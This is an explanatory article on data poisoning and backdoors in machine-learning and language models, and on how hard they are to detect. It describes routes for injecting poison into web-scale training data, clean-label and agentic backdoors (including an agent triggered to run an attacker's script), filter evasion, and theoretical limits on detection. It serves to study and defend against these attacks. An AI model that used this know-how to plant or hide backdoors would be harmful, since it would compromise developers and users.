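# Detecting and containing data poisoning when the malicious data is unlabelled

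## How data poisoning works and where it enters training

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples it receives, so anyone who controls some of the examples has some control over how the model behaves. The attack takes place before the model goes into use, unlike prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a finished model will read. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

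A poisoned sample is a training example (such as a document, an image, or a question-and-answer pair) that an attacker added or altered. Defenders struggle to find them because they are usually unlabelled and mixed in with far more clean samples.

### From collection to use

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is trained in several stages on different kinds of data. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of general text, most of it scraped from the public web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens, which is more text than any team of people can read.

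The developer next fine-tunes the model on far smaller and more carefully chosen data. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers, then often collects human judgements about which of two answers is better and trains the model to produce the preferred kind. After release, the developer may use user feedback and new data to train the next version.

An outsider can poison pretraining data without breaking into any system. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other cybersecurity agencies, describes two methods. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what it serves. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a known schedule, so an attacker can make edits just before one and have them copied before an editor reverts them. An attacker can also post in ordinary comment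 sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated comments on real web pages and found that a small share passed through text extraction and quality filtering into what would become training data. The outsider can't ensure that poisoned text reaches training, because the crawler may skip the page or a filter may drop it.

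Contractors and volunteers have a more direct path into the training data because they write the fine-tuning examples. Organisations tend to gather instruction data from crowd workers and open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit the difficulty of vetting those contributions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, think an attacker could possibly infiltrate a contractor, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web.

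An insider can poison data after it has passed the intake checks. The NSA guidance therefore recommends that organisations protect data against both their own staff and intruders from the moment it arrives. A company that builds on someone else's pretrained model also inherits the effects of any poisoning in that model, even if every sample the company adds is clean.

### What the attacker wants

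The crudest attacks aim to make the model worse at everything. In the 2008 spam-filter attack, the attackers supplied training examples of spam stuffed with words that are common in legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject real messages. These attacks tend to be easy to detect because accuracy drops on any ordinary test.

A targeted attack aims at a single error, or a handful, and leaves everything else alone. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how little this can take. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to call one particular photograph of a fish a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary dog picture *b* and searches for a new image *x* that makes the following sum as small as possible, where *t* is the fish photograph:

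‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here *f* is the network's internal representation of an image just before it assigns a label. The first term pulls the new image's representation towards that of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog picture, and β sets how strictly. The resulting image looks like a dog to a person, so an honest annotator labels it "dog", but its internal representation is close to that of the fish. Training the network to label this image "dog" shifts the boundary between the classes, and the real fish photograph ends up on the dog side.

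Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times with a different target each time, adding one poisoned image per run. Every run succeeded, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The setting favoured the attack because they retrained only an existing network's last layer, which had more adjustable weights than training images and so could fit every example, including the poisoned one. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

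*Poison Frogs!* (2018) introduced the term clean-label attack for poisoning in which each altered example still carries a correct label, so it looks right on inspection. The attacker needs no influence over the labelling and can leave the images online for a scraper to collect. Insiders could also use the method. *MetaPoison* (2020), which extended such attacks to networks trained from scratch, gives the example of a malicious employee trying to avoid detection.

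A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present, so tests without the trigger don't reveal it. In the first well-known example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to assign the attacker's label to anything with the patch. In a language model, the trigger may be an odd phrase that makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

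A victim can now sometimes trigger a backdoor through ordinary use, although NIST describes backdoors as requiring control over both the training data and the input at the time of use, because someone has to supply the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer, and planted a backdoor that makes the agent download and execute the attacker's script. One of their triggers was any file path containing a certain company's name. A victim who types such a path during normal work activates the backdoor without any further action by the attacker.

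Their poisoned documents also resemble a clean-label attack, although pretraining documents strictly have no labels. The most effective ones stated the rule in passing, for instance in a routine note about a software fix, rather than acting out the bad behaviour in a sample conversation. A reviewer looking for strange strings or fake chat transcripts would have found neither in them.

### Measuring a detector and an attack

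Suppose a detector checks 10,000 documents, 100 of them poisoned, and flags the ones it scores as suspicious. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the detector catches: 80 of 100, or 80%. The rest, 20%, is the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that the detector wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision runs the other way and asks how many of the flagged samples are in fact poisoned. The answer is 80 of 278, about 29%, so a reviewer working through the flagged pile would find mostly innocent documents. (The gap between 80% and 29% comes from how rare poison is, and "Choosing a threshold when poison is rare" works through the arithmetic.)

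In practice, the defender can fill in only the bottom row of this table. They know how many documents the detector flagged, but usually not how many of those are poisoned.

Attack success rate measures how often the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, which for a backdoor means how often it misbehaves when the trigger is present. It describes the trained model, not the detector. The rate depends heavily on how experimenters count successes. For their largest model, Hu and colleagues report 92.7% when they count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts runs the malicious command, and 50.9% when they count each attempt separately. They defend the first method by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once.

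### How many poisoned samples an attack needs

Researchers long expressed the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Anthropic, which took part in the Souly study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, calls this measure unrealistic because for a large model it implies an amount of poisoned text that would probably never exist.

Souly and colleagues tested the alternative, that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times, for a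 total of 72 training runs.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger string. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers gave the finished model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, of its outputs. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

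The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The amount of clean data made little difference, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest. The runs on halved and doubled corpora varied the clean data while holding model size fixed. Without them, the result could be explained by bigger models learning faster from rare examples, which would offset the dilution.

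The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other backdoors. The team resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning. The backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the full dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

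The "near-constant" number can still vary between training runs. On the same GPT-3.5 task, the number of samples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. Some other attacks do depend on the share of the data that is poisoned, and later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. The section "Limiting the harm from poison that filters miss" covers both.

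A fixed count means that poison gets rarer as corpora grow. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. An attack at the old benchmark of 0.1% would have needed roughly 155,000 such documents in the larger corpus. If the count still held at 11 trillion tokens, which the study did not test, about one token in 26 million would be poison. As the corpus grows, the attacker's work stays the same, but the defender has to search more clean text to find the same 250 documents and, at any given false-positive rate, discard more of it.

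A filter's recall also has to be judged by how many poisoned documents it leaves behind. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents of the kind in this experiment, a filter with 70% recall leaves 300, which is enough for the attack to work. A filter with 80% recall leaves 200, and the experiment did not test any number between the 100 that failed and the 250 that worked. The result also weakens the NSA's suggestion, published five months before the study, to add clean data to "outnumber" the poison so that the model forgets it, provided the poisoned examples are few. There were very few in these experiments, and outnumbering them with clean data did not help.

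The figure of 250 documents comes mainly from experiments on a low-stakes behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, well below the size of leading systems. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and Hu and colleagues have since partly answered that question. Their backdoor, which makes an agent run a malicious command, had a success rate of zero with 250 documents in models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. The 92.7% result used poison making up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly half a million documents.

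The harder behaviour can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Hu and colleagues measured success after full clean fine-tuning, whereas the 250-document result comes from models tested straight after pretraining. Hu and colleagues' documents were also shorter, at around 200 tokens each compared with 1,680, so 250 of them held about an eighth as much poisoned text. The team ran each low-dose setting only once, and the results were erratic. With 50,000 documents, the success rate was 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter one. These runs are too noisy to show whether this kind of backdoor also takes a fixed number of poisoned documents.

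## Why poisoned data comes without labels

Poisoning is deliberate by definition, so whether a sample counts as poisoned depends partly on why someone made it. The defender has to guess that purpose from the content and perhaps a web address and a date. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical defender as having only the dataset, without knowing how many samples are poisoned, which ones they are, what the attacker wants or which kind of attack it is.

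### Different motives can produce the same text

A comment under a car review that calls Citroëns more reliable than Renaults could come from a satisfied owner, a dealer, or someone who wants future chatbots to recommend Citroëns. Graf and colleagues used text like this, about the same two brands, as poison, and it shifted the preferences of the models they trained. They also tested whether pages were less likely to pass filtering when a planted comment replaced a genuine one. Of the pages whose comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed the later filters with the planted comment and 7.2% with the original, a difference they did not consider significant.

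Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed cruder poison, such as text meant to make a model produce gibberish. But about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived, presumably because a good rewrite preserves what a text claims.

People deliberately disrupt AI training for various reasons. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes protesters who hope to make chatbots unreliable, and artists who use Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters images so that AI systems struggle to learn from them. *Train in Vain* (2026) presents a way for owners of code datasets to deter unauthorised training by altering the code without breaking it. After fine-tuning on a dataset with only 1% of its contents altered, a model called StarCoderBase was about as capable as before.

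All of these count as poisoning, whatever the motive. The code example also shows that poisoned data needn't be defective, because the altered programs would work when a reviewer ran them.

Plenty of defective content is innocent. Programmers misremember the names of functions, and satirists write falsehoods to amuse people. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes how Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because conversations with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. Some of those users may have wanted to corrupt the bot and others just to provoke it, but their messages would have looked much the same. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that when a model performs poorly, its developer will find it hard to tell whether the cause is poisoning, a noisy corpus or a badly tuned training run.

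### How ordinary filters treat known poison

The nearest thing to a labelled sample of real-world poison comes from people who say they are poisoning data. Poison Fountain is a web service whose developer describes its output as poisoned training data. Website operators can redirect AI crawlers to it, and it answers every request with newly generated text or code. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 Poison Fountain responses and tested what would happen to them as a training set was assembled.

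Three of the researchers first read 322 of these documents, looking for nonexistent functions, misuse of real ones, false factual claims and broken logic. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One program had its two branches swapped, so it recorded a value as missing exactly when it was present. A fluent baseball report named a team that does not exist, the Fort Worth Astros.

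The auditors found defects in 66.5% of the documents. They found none in the other third, although all the documents came from a service built for poisoning, so anyone labelling by content alone would have marked that third as clean. Ordinary code has bugs too, and the team did not audit ordinary code from GitHub in the same way, so it's unclear how unusual a 66.5% defect rate is.

The team then ran the documents through public curation pipelines, the fixed series of filters that turn raw data into a training set. The pipeline for the StarCoder2 code model kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of raw GitHub code. It removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits, and none of those steps tests whether a program does what it should. The share of defective documents barely moved, from 66.5% before filtering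 to 65.2% after. (These figures describe what would happen if someone uploaded the code to public repositories, since StarCoder2 draws on those.)

The results for text varied far more. FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline are public collections of web text, and the table gives the share of documents that each collection's pipeline kept.

| | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
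| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Two of the pipelines remove a large share of the Poison Fountain text (top row), but most of that text imitates technical documentation, and the pipelines discard real documentation at similar or higher rates. One rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text, and it removed real documentation even more often. A defender who treated removal by the FineWeb pipeline as a sign of poisoning would flag genuine manuals more often than fake ones.

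(The unfiltered pages did badly mainly because only 28% of them were in English. Among those that passed the language check, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%.)

Filters trained to recognize good writing did no better. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM-baseline's quality classifier directly, 42.6% of Poison Fountain text scored high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Fluent text in the style of a manual gets a high score whether or not its facts are right.

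Poison Fountain's effect on models is unknown, so the team repeated the exercise with three published sets of poison that earlier researchers had shown to work. One plants a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews, another makes a coding assistant suggest insecure code, and the third makes a chatbot answer harmful requests that contain a trigger. In every test, the poisoned documents survived filtering at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. Sometimes the poison survived more often, as in the chatbot set, where the attackers had replaced brief refusals with long, fluent answers that are more likely to pass a filter that checks length.

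Some output from tools like these has already reached sources of training data. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, stored 564 distinct documents from three sites. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, 55 from a similar trap built by a blogger, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. A search of part of the released FineWeb dataset, covering more than 443 million documents, found one Nepenthes page. Poison Fountain could not have appeared there, because it launched after FineWeb's last crawl.

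The Nepenthes page is bad training data, but it may not be poison. The tool exists mainly to waste crawlers' time, so the nonsense it generates may reach a training set only as a side effect.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the output they collected, so their study doesn't show that it would do harm. The earlier finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't establish whether it would, because those documents all repeated one trigger. Each defect the auditors confirmed in Poison Fountain's output appeared only once in the 2,000 documents. This may make the poison weaker, but it also makes it harder to find, since a defender can't search for other copies of a known false statement. The strings that did recur were real function names and licence notices, which also appear in ordinary code.

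### When a trigger is a natural feature

A careful expert could in principle spot an inverted branch or an invented baseball team. But *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that with some backdoors, the poisoned examples may contain nothing wrong.

Many defences treat poisoned samples as outliers, an approach from robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from partly corrupted data. The guarantees of robust statistics depend on knowing something about the clean data, such as that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, a trigger can only be described as a pattern that appears in some images and helps predict the label, a description that also fits natural features such as whiskers or antlers.

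Their main example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that has a class called "tennis ball". If someone pastes a small tennis ball onto a picture of something else, a classifier trained on ImageNet tends to label the picture a tennis ball. This fits most definitions of a backdoor, because a small addition to the input gives control over the output, yet no attacker has touched the training data. Other researchers had found that adding antlers to pictures in another dataset makes a classifier more likely to classify them as "deer".

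An attacker can poison data without mislabelling it. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels alone. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the classifier more likely to label it a cat. To catch this attack, a detector would have to flag correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats.

Telling a relevant feature from an irrelevant one requires knowing what the labels mean. A tennis ball seems a good reason to answer "tennis ball", and a hat seems to have nothing to do with being a cat, but the images and labels show only that each object occurs with its label. This argument covers only what a defender can learn from the data's content. Other evidence could still help, such as a log showing that one account uploaded every image containing a hat.

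Two later studies found the same ambiguity in finished models, where finding a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched for triggers in code models that had learned from clean data and found them across 44 combinations of model, task and target output. The triggers included ordinary variable names that happened to appear with one answer in the training set. They were weaker than planted triggers, but the samples containing them were harder to separate from clean ones in the model's internal representations. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, summarise a multi-year US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. They say that learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, make it harder to tell a flawed model from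 an attacked one.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor detector must assume something about the data or the attack. For example, some detectors assume that poisoned samples cluster apart from clean ones inside the model, and others assume that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can design poison that violates it. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, which they think is harder for an attacker to get around.

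To define strength, they take any feature, such as "contains a red square", and imagine training many models on random parts of the dataset. Let *g(k)* be the average score that these models give to the labelled answer on images with the feature, when exactly *k* of the training images have it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more such image:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because the model learns a lot about it from each new picture. Sky is a weak one because the model learns very little from one more picture containing it. The assumption is that if the attacker has planted *p* samples, then at a chosen fraction of *p* the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every other feature found in *p* images.

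The attacker's goal partly supports the assumption. Before the poisoning, the model doesn't respond to the trigger, so *g(0)* is low. A successful attack makes *g(p)* high, so *g* has to rise steeply somewhere in between. This doesn't guarantee that the trigger is stronger than every natural feature. The paper argues that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. That may be a fair point about the model's weaknesses, but a defender who acted on it would delete clean data and leave the poison in place.

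The researchers tested the idea on eight attacks against CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and trained 100,000 models for each attack. They first checked whether the trigger was the strongest feature, using labels that showed which images were poisoned. It seemed to be in seven attacks, where a randomly chosen poisoned image outranked a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In the eighth attack, the figure was only 60.9%. Poison made up 5% of that dataset, and the random half used to train each model already contained so many poisoned images that one more changed nothing. Training on random 30% portions instead raised the figure to 99.3%. A defender without labels would have found this problem much harder to diagnose.

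The working detector, which had no list of poisoned images, scored between 74.4% and 95.5% on the same measure. Even so, deleting the tenth of the images it scored highest (a fifth in one case) and retraining stopped all eight attacks, though it lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Where poison made up 1.5% of the data, at least 85% of the deleted images must have been clean. The section "How much a detector can prove" covers the formal limits on this kind of detection.

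### Asking someone else for the labels

A defender could hire people to inspect the data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this with 48 annotators from three professional data-labelling companies. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of the images in each set using a different attack for each, and gave each set to three annotators. The annotators saw each image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

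They caught about 92% of the poisoned samples when only the label was wrong, and about 89% when the attacker had altered both the label and the image. When the attacker had altered only the image and left a correct label, as in clean-label poisoning, they missed over 86%, compared with the 90% they would have missed by flagging a random tenth of the images.

The annotators also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. If that average applied to the clean-label sets, an annotator would flag roughly 14 poisoned images and 82 clean ones in each set of 1,000. About 15% of the flagged images would be poisoned, compared with 10% of the original set, so the inspection would have achieved little.

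CIFAR-10 images are tiny and blurry, and Zeng and colleagues say more work is needed on whether people do better with sharper ones. Forensic specialists with more time might also do better than annotators. But many clean-label attacks limit their changes so that people won't notice them, and Han and colleagues note that the work of carefully examining every sample grows with the dataset. Many defences also need a reference set of clean data and can fail if reviewers mistakenly let a few poisoned samples into it, as "Using a small set of verified examples" explains.

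Language models can read far more than people can. Zhang and colleagues gave six of them the human auditors' definitions of a defect and asked them to judge the same Poison Fountain documents. The team measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judges agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the three humans.

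Some models looked better in aggregate. GPT-5.4-mini found defects in 64.6% of the documents, close to the human figure of 68.0%, but it often picked different documents, and its kappa was only 0.48. A model like that might help estimate a source's overall defect rate, but it would be a poor guide to which documents to delete. Even the estimate is risky without some human labels to check it, since other models' estimates ranged from 38.2% to 81.7%.

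All six models were more likely than the humans to miss broken logic and misused functions, which a judge can catch only by reading the whole document. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026, so stronger ones may well narrow the gap. But stronger models would still be labelling defects, and people could find no defects in a third of Poison Fountain's output.

In some fields, developers take their labels from existing tools. People who build machine-learning malware detectors, for example, often train them on files that antivirus programs have already judged. EMBER, one such dataset, gets its labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through many antivirus engines. Ordinary users can submit files to VirusTotal, and subscribers can collect those files and the verdicts.

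Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that an attacker can exploit the use of antivirus verdicts as training labels without knowing anything about the detector that will be trained on them. Antivirus engines rely heavily on specific patterns in a file, while learned detectors respond more to the file as a whole. A small edit can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict even though the file looks almost the same to the detector, and anyone who then collects the file for training gets the wrong label.

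In a laboratory version with 13 antivirus engines, the researchers tried to make eight detectors misclassify 60 chosen files, half of them malware and half harmless. After training on the poisoned data, the detectors misclassified 92% of them on average, although the poison for each file made up only 0.06% of the training set. Performance on other files hardly changed. Even against the strongest of six defences, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average.

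On the real VirusTotal, the researchers made harmless files trigger enough alarms to pass the threshold that dataset builders commonly use to label a file malicious. They also greatly reduced the number of alarms for malware, but they describe the mislabelling of malware as harmless as a potential risk, not a confirmed one. In the laboratory version, the wrong labels on the poisoned files came from the antivirus results, so a defender who rechecked the labels against those results would have found that they matched.

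## How much a detector can prove

Neither annotators nor language models could reliably identify poisoned samples by reading them. A detector can instead compare a dataset's statistics with those expected of clean data. How much this comparison can prove depends mostly on what the defender already knows about the clean data and the attack.

### Poisoned data as a mixture

The usual starting point is to treat each sample as a random draw from a probability distribution, which specifies how likely every possible sample is. Let P0 be the distribution of clean samples and Pb the distribution of the attacker's samples. If a fraction γ of the data is poisoned, each sample comes from Pb with probability γ and from P0 otherwise. The dataset as a whole then follows the mixture

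P1 = (1 − γ)P0 + γPb

and detecting the poison means telling P1 from P0.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from a single sample. Any property a sample might have, such as containing a certain word, has some probability under each distribution. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities for any property. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same sample. If a fair coin decides which distribution a sample comes from, the best possible guess is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2.

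Mixing poison into clean data shrinks this distance in proportion to the poisoned share γ, so TV(P0, P1) = γ × TV(P0, Pb). When poison makes up 0.1% of the dataset, the distance between P0 and P1 is at most 0.001, even if the poison looks nothing like clean data.

### Why the data doesn't determine the poisoned share

Suppose 55% of the product reviews in a corpus are favourable. A defender who doesn't know what share of honest reviews are favourable can't tell from this figure whether the data is entirely clean or an attacker wrote a large part of it.

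Suppose the defender does know that exactly half of honest reviews are favourable. Something has shifted the corpus, but many different amounts of poison could have done so:

| Poisoned share of the corpus | Favourable reviews among the poisoned ones | Favourable reviews overall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100% | 55% |
| 20% | 75% | 55% |
| 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 100% | 55% | 55% |

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, proved that this ambiguity is general and remains even if the defender has unlimited amounts of both clean and contaminated data. They restore a unique answer by assuming that the contamination has no clean-looking part, meaning that Pb can't be written as a mixture of P0 and another distribution. Only the first row of the table satisfies this assumption. In the second row, the poisoned reviews are statistically the same as a batch in which half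 follow the honest pattern and the other half are all favourable.

An attacker has good reason to violate this assumption, since poison that mostly resembles clean data is harder to find. Without the assumption, the 10% in the first row is only a minimum. Blanchard and colleagues show how to calculate such a minimum from a clean reference sample, at a chosen level of confidence and for any two distributions. They also prove that no equally general method can give a useful maximum unless the number of possible samples is finite. A test can therefore give good evidence that a dataset contains something besides clean data, but it can't prove that the dataset has no poison.

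A positive result does not prove contamination, because the test detects any departure from the reference sample. Honest reviews, for example, may have become more favourable because the product improved.

### What different defenders can know

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turned backdoor detection into a formal game. A fair coin decides whether an attacker poisons a dataset of N samples, and a detector has to determine which way the coin fell. Its error is the average of its miss rate and its false-alarm rate, so random guessing has an error of 1/2. They define four types of detector, each with more information than the last:

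| Detector | Evidence about the dataset | Information about clean data | Information about the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model only | Some clean samples | None |
| Type 1 | The training data | Some clean samples | None |
| Type 2 | The training data | The exact distribution, P0 | None |
| Type 3 | The training data | The exact distribution, P0 | The exact distribution, Pb |

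Each type can do at least as well as the one before it, because anyone with the training data can train the model, and anyone with P0 can generate clean samples. Any limit on Type 2 therefore also applies to Types 0 and 1. Someone screening a training set is at best a Type 1 detector, and a defender with no confirmed clean samples is worse off than Type 1.

Even Type 3, which has complete information about both distributions, has a minimum error:

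error ≥ 1/2 − (γN/2) × TV(P0, Pb)

The proof takes three steps. The best possible error is 1/2 minus half the distance between a whole clean dataset and a whole poisoned one. That distance is at most N times the distance for a single sample, and the distance for a single sample is γ × TV(P0, Pb). Since γN is the expected number of poisoned samples, 250 of them at a distance of 0.001 from clean data give

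1/2 − (250 × 0.001)/2 = 0.375

The best possible test would be wrong at least 37.5% of the time, even for a defender who knew exactly how the attacker generates poison.

Poison this close to clean data could also do only limited harm, because training can't create a statistical difference that was absent from the data. In this example, the poison could raise the probability that the finished model has a backdoor by at most 25 percentage points. To succeed nearly every time with 250 samples, an attacker would need a distance of about 0.004 or more, and at that distance the formula no longer rules out a perfect detector. The documents in the Souly experiments contained a trigger string and random tokens, which made them so unlike ordinary text that their distance would have been close to 1.

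So for attacks that work, this bound is seldom the main obstacle. The defender's larger problem is not knowing Pb.

### No detector works against every attacker

Pichler and colleagues study that problem in a setting that looks easy, where the clean and poisoned distributions must be almost completely different, with a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.999, for example. They show that if the number of possible samples is unlimited and the distributions may overlap even slightly, then for every detector without information about the poison, there is some attack that it detects no better than guessing. This holds for any finite dataset, even if the defender knows the clean distribution exactly.

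The proof relies on a secret list. Suppose there are a trillion possible samples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker picks a billion of them at random to form the list and draws every poisoned sample from it. The total variation (TV) distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is 0.999, because all the poison comes from the list and only 0.1% of clean samples do. A defender with the list would spot the poison almost immediately.

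Without the list, a detector can't tell a single poisoned sample from a clean one. Only repeated samples could reveal the attack, because draws from a list of a billion samples repeat sooner than draws from all trillion possible samples. But a dataset of 1,000 poisoned samples has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a repeat, and that chance falls towards zero as the list and the number of possible samples grow.

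For a finite number of possible samples, the same argument gives a minimum dataset size below which no detector can guarantee a given error. Pichler and colleagues calculated it for an error of 10% and a minimum TV of 0.999:

| Dataset | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---:|
| Iris (measurements of flowers) | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | 10⁹ |
| MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) | 10⁹⁴² |
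| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no one will collect enough images for a universal detector. Reaching these minimums doesn't guarantee success either. The paper does prove that one simple detector succeeds with enough data. This detector counts how often each possible sample occurs and raises an alarm if the counts are too far from the clean distribution. But even for a table with only 100 possible records, 1% poison and an error of 10%, the guarantee requires about 380 million rows.

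This worst-case impossibility result shows that, for every detector, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it. It does not rule out detecting a particular attack on real photographs or text, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors have worked in specific settings.

The attack in the proof may also be harmless. Its list is random, so it contains no pattern that a model could learn and apply to new inputs. The definition of an attack also doesn't require the poison to change the model's behaviour. A universal detector would therefore have to catch harmless poison as well as dangerous poison, which is more than a defender needs.

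The paper uses a small example, with two classes of points on a plane, to show that an attack can be both harmful and hidden. The detector multiplies each point by its label (1 or −1), measures the result along one fixed direction, and tests whether the measurements follow the expected bell curve. The attacker knows this direction, flips the labels of half the 150 points, and moves those points so that the measurements keep the same distribution. The test detects nothing unusual, but the poisoned data changes how a classifier separates the two classes.

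A second test would have caught this attack easily. According to the paper's formula, the poisoned points lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones along the direction perpendicular to the first. But an attacker who knew about both tests could design an attack to evade both. The paper recommends assuming that the attacker can adapt to the defence and that the defence can't adapt in response.

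### Backdoors planted by the trainer

Some of the strongest impossibility results come from cryptography, but they assume a more powerful attacker than one who can only poison data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

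The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a hidden check that reverses the model's decision when an application contains a valid signature. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one where the backdoor changes the decision. This guarantee holds only if the bank can query the model but not inspect its internals.

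The second construction remains undetectable even if the bank has every weight and all the training data, but it applies only to certain small networks whose training begins by choosing random numbers. The company uses the bank's data and follows the prescribed procedure, except that it chooses the random numbers in a special way. Telling these numbers apart from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

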